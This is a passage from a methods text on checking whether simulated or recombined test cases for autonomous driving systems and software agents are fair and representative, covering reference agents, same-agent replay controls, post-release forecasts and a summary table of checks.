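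The reference should have the same information and controls as the tested agent. Otherwise, its success may not show that the tested agent could have succeeded. For example, a planner that receives the true position of every vehicle can brake for a car hidden behind a lorry. This shows that the crash was physically avoidable, but not that a driver relying on cameras could have known to brake. Similarly, an agent with access to the whole order database can solve a task that the tested agent can't solve with its tools.

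Testers of software agents can also run a reference that does nothing. If it passes, the task was already complete at the start, or the grader accepts anything.

An unfair case can still be useful, and Song and colleagues note that unavoidable collisions can be relevant for testing. If no driver could avoid the crash, a good one still brakes to reduce the impact speed. The tester can score that speed and leave the case out of the failure rate.

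### The same agent on its own recordings

All these checks examine single cases. To find out whether a test as a whole changes an agent's behaviour, a tester can resume the agent from its own recordings and compare the results with what it really did. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 to separate the effect of the test environment from that of old conversations. The general method is as follows:

1. Choose episodes by the agent, and cut them at points that don't depend on how they ended.
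2. Restore each situation and let the same version of the agent continue in the test environment.
3. Compare its failures, and other actions such as lane changes or tool calls, with those in the original episodes.

Wagner and colleagues rebuilt a real drive in a simulator. In the real drive, an automated prototype was travelling at 100 km/h when another car cut in and braked. When they ran the same driving software in the simulator, it reacted about a second earlier than it had on the road and changed lanes instead of only braking. They estimated that the accident risk was more than ten times as high in the real drive as in the simulated one.

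Wagner and colleagues traced most of the difference to the sensors. On the road, the sensors overestimated the distance to the other car by 1.4 metres, which at 100 km/h explains only about 0.05 seconds of the difference. The larger error was a delay in the measured speeds. Converting the recording into smooth simulated movement removed this delay, so the simulated car detected the braking sooner than the real one had. When the researchers created 300 variations of the drive, the risk estimates clustered around the simulated result, not the real one.

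This was one manoeuvre, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But the other car's path was possible and realistic, so checking the traffic alone would have missed the error. Only the comparison with the same software's real behaviour revealed it.

The comparison needs many episodes when failures are rare. A tester needs about 2,300 original episodes and 2,300 resumed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that a test environment has raised a failure rate from 1% to 2%. Detecting differences in more common actions takes fewer episodes. In Wagner and colleagues' example, the unexpected lane change was obvious after one run.

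Recombined cases need an additional control for the editing. The tester can cut an episode, rejoin the same two pieces with the software used to make the recombined cases, and let the agent continue from a point after the join. This *sham join* changes formatting and perhaps names or message numbers, but not the situation. If the agent fails more often than in an ordinary resumed episode, the editing caused the extra failures. The tester can then join two different episodes by the same agent. Any further change comes from the combination, and may be a real response to a new situation.

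None of these controls shows how another agent will react to the same recordings. That agent may recognise that the history is not its own, or drive so differently that the replayed traffic no longer fits its actions.

### Forecasts checked after release

The most direct test of representativeness is to publish a forecast and compare it with real use, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT's failure rates. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to check for, but only after users have encountered the failures, and it misses errors that cancel each other out.

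Testers can forecast how often situations will occur, as well as how often the agent will fail. Suppose testers assume that a certain cut-in happens once in 10,000 drives. They should then see about ten in 100,000 new drives, and if they see none, the assumption is almost certainly wrong. Rarer situations take far more drives to check.

### After the join

A case can pass every check at the join and become invalid later. Suppose a refund test joins two conversations that both concern a pending order, so the status matches. Five messages later, the customer asks for the money back on the gift card used for the second order, but the database shows the first customer paid by credit card. Such problems accumulated quickly in CodeAlchemist's results, where the share of valid programs halved between the first statement and the third.

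The tested agent's own behaviour can also invalidate a case. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues define a test case as the tested car's starting state plus the complete series of states of the other road users. The tested car's response isn't part of the test case, so no check before the run can establish that the other road users' movements will still make sense. For example, a replayed car following the tested car is realistic until the tested car brakes and the replayed car doesn't react.

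Testers should repeat the quick checks after every step and disregard everything from the first violation onward. A failure before that point is still valid evidence. Dropping the interrupted runs can make the rest unrepresentative, as with Mandel and colleagues' empty queues, so testers should report how many runs each agent lost this way.

| Check | Requirement | What it catches | Main weakness |
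|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits and maps | Runs, reachable | Jumps, overlaps, impossible bends | Misses hidden conditions and events between frames |
| Matching preconditions | Reachable | Contradictory facts | Misses facts that the fragment doesn't mention |
| Re-execution from the start | Reachable | Situations the environment can't produce | May miss rare routes |
| Distance from recordings | Plausible | Values unlike any in the data | Rejects new hazards, accepts familiar-looking nonsense |
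| Human ratings | Plausible | Behaviour that looks senseless | Small samples, no frequencies |
| Language-model judges | Plausible | Unknown, for lack of tests with unrealistic cases | May be consistently wrong |
| Reachable-set analysis | Fair | Crashes that no car could avoid | May treat an unavoidable crash as avoidable |
| Reference driver or agent | Fair | Nothing for certain, but a success proves the case solvable | A weak reference rejects fair cases |
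| Same-agent control | Representative | Effects of the test environment and editing | Doesn't carry over to other agents |
| Forecast checked after release | Representative | Errors anywhere in the method | Comes late, and errors may cancel |
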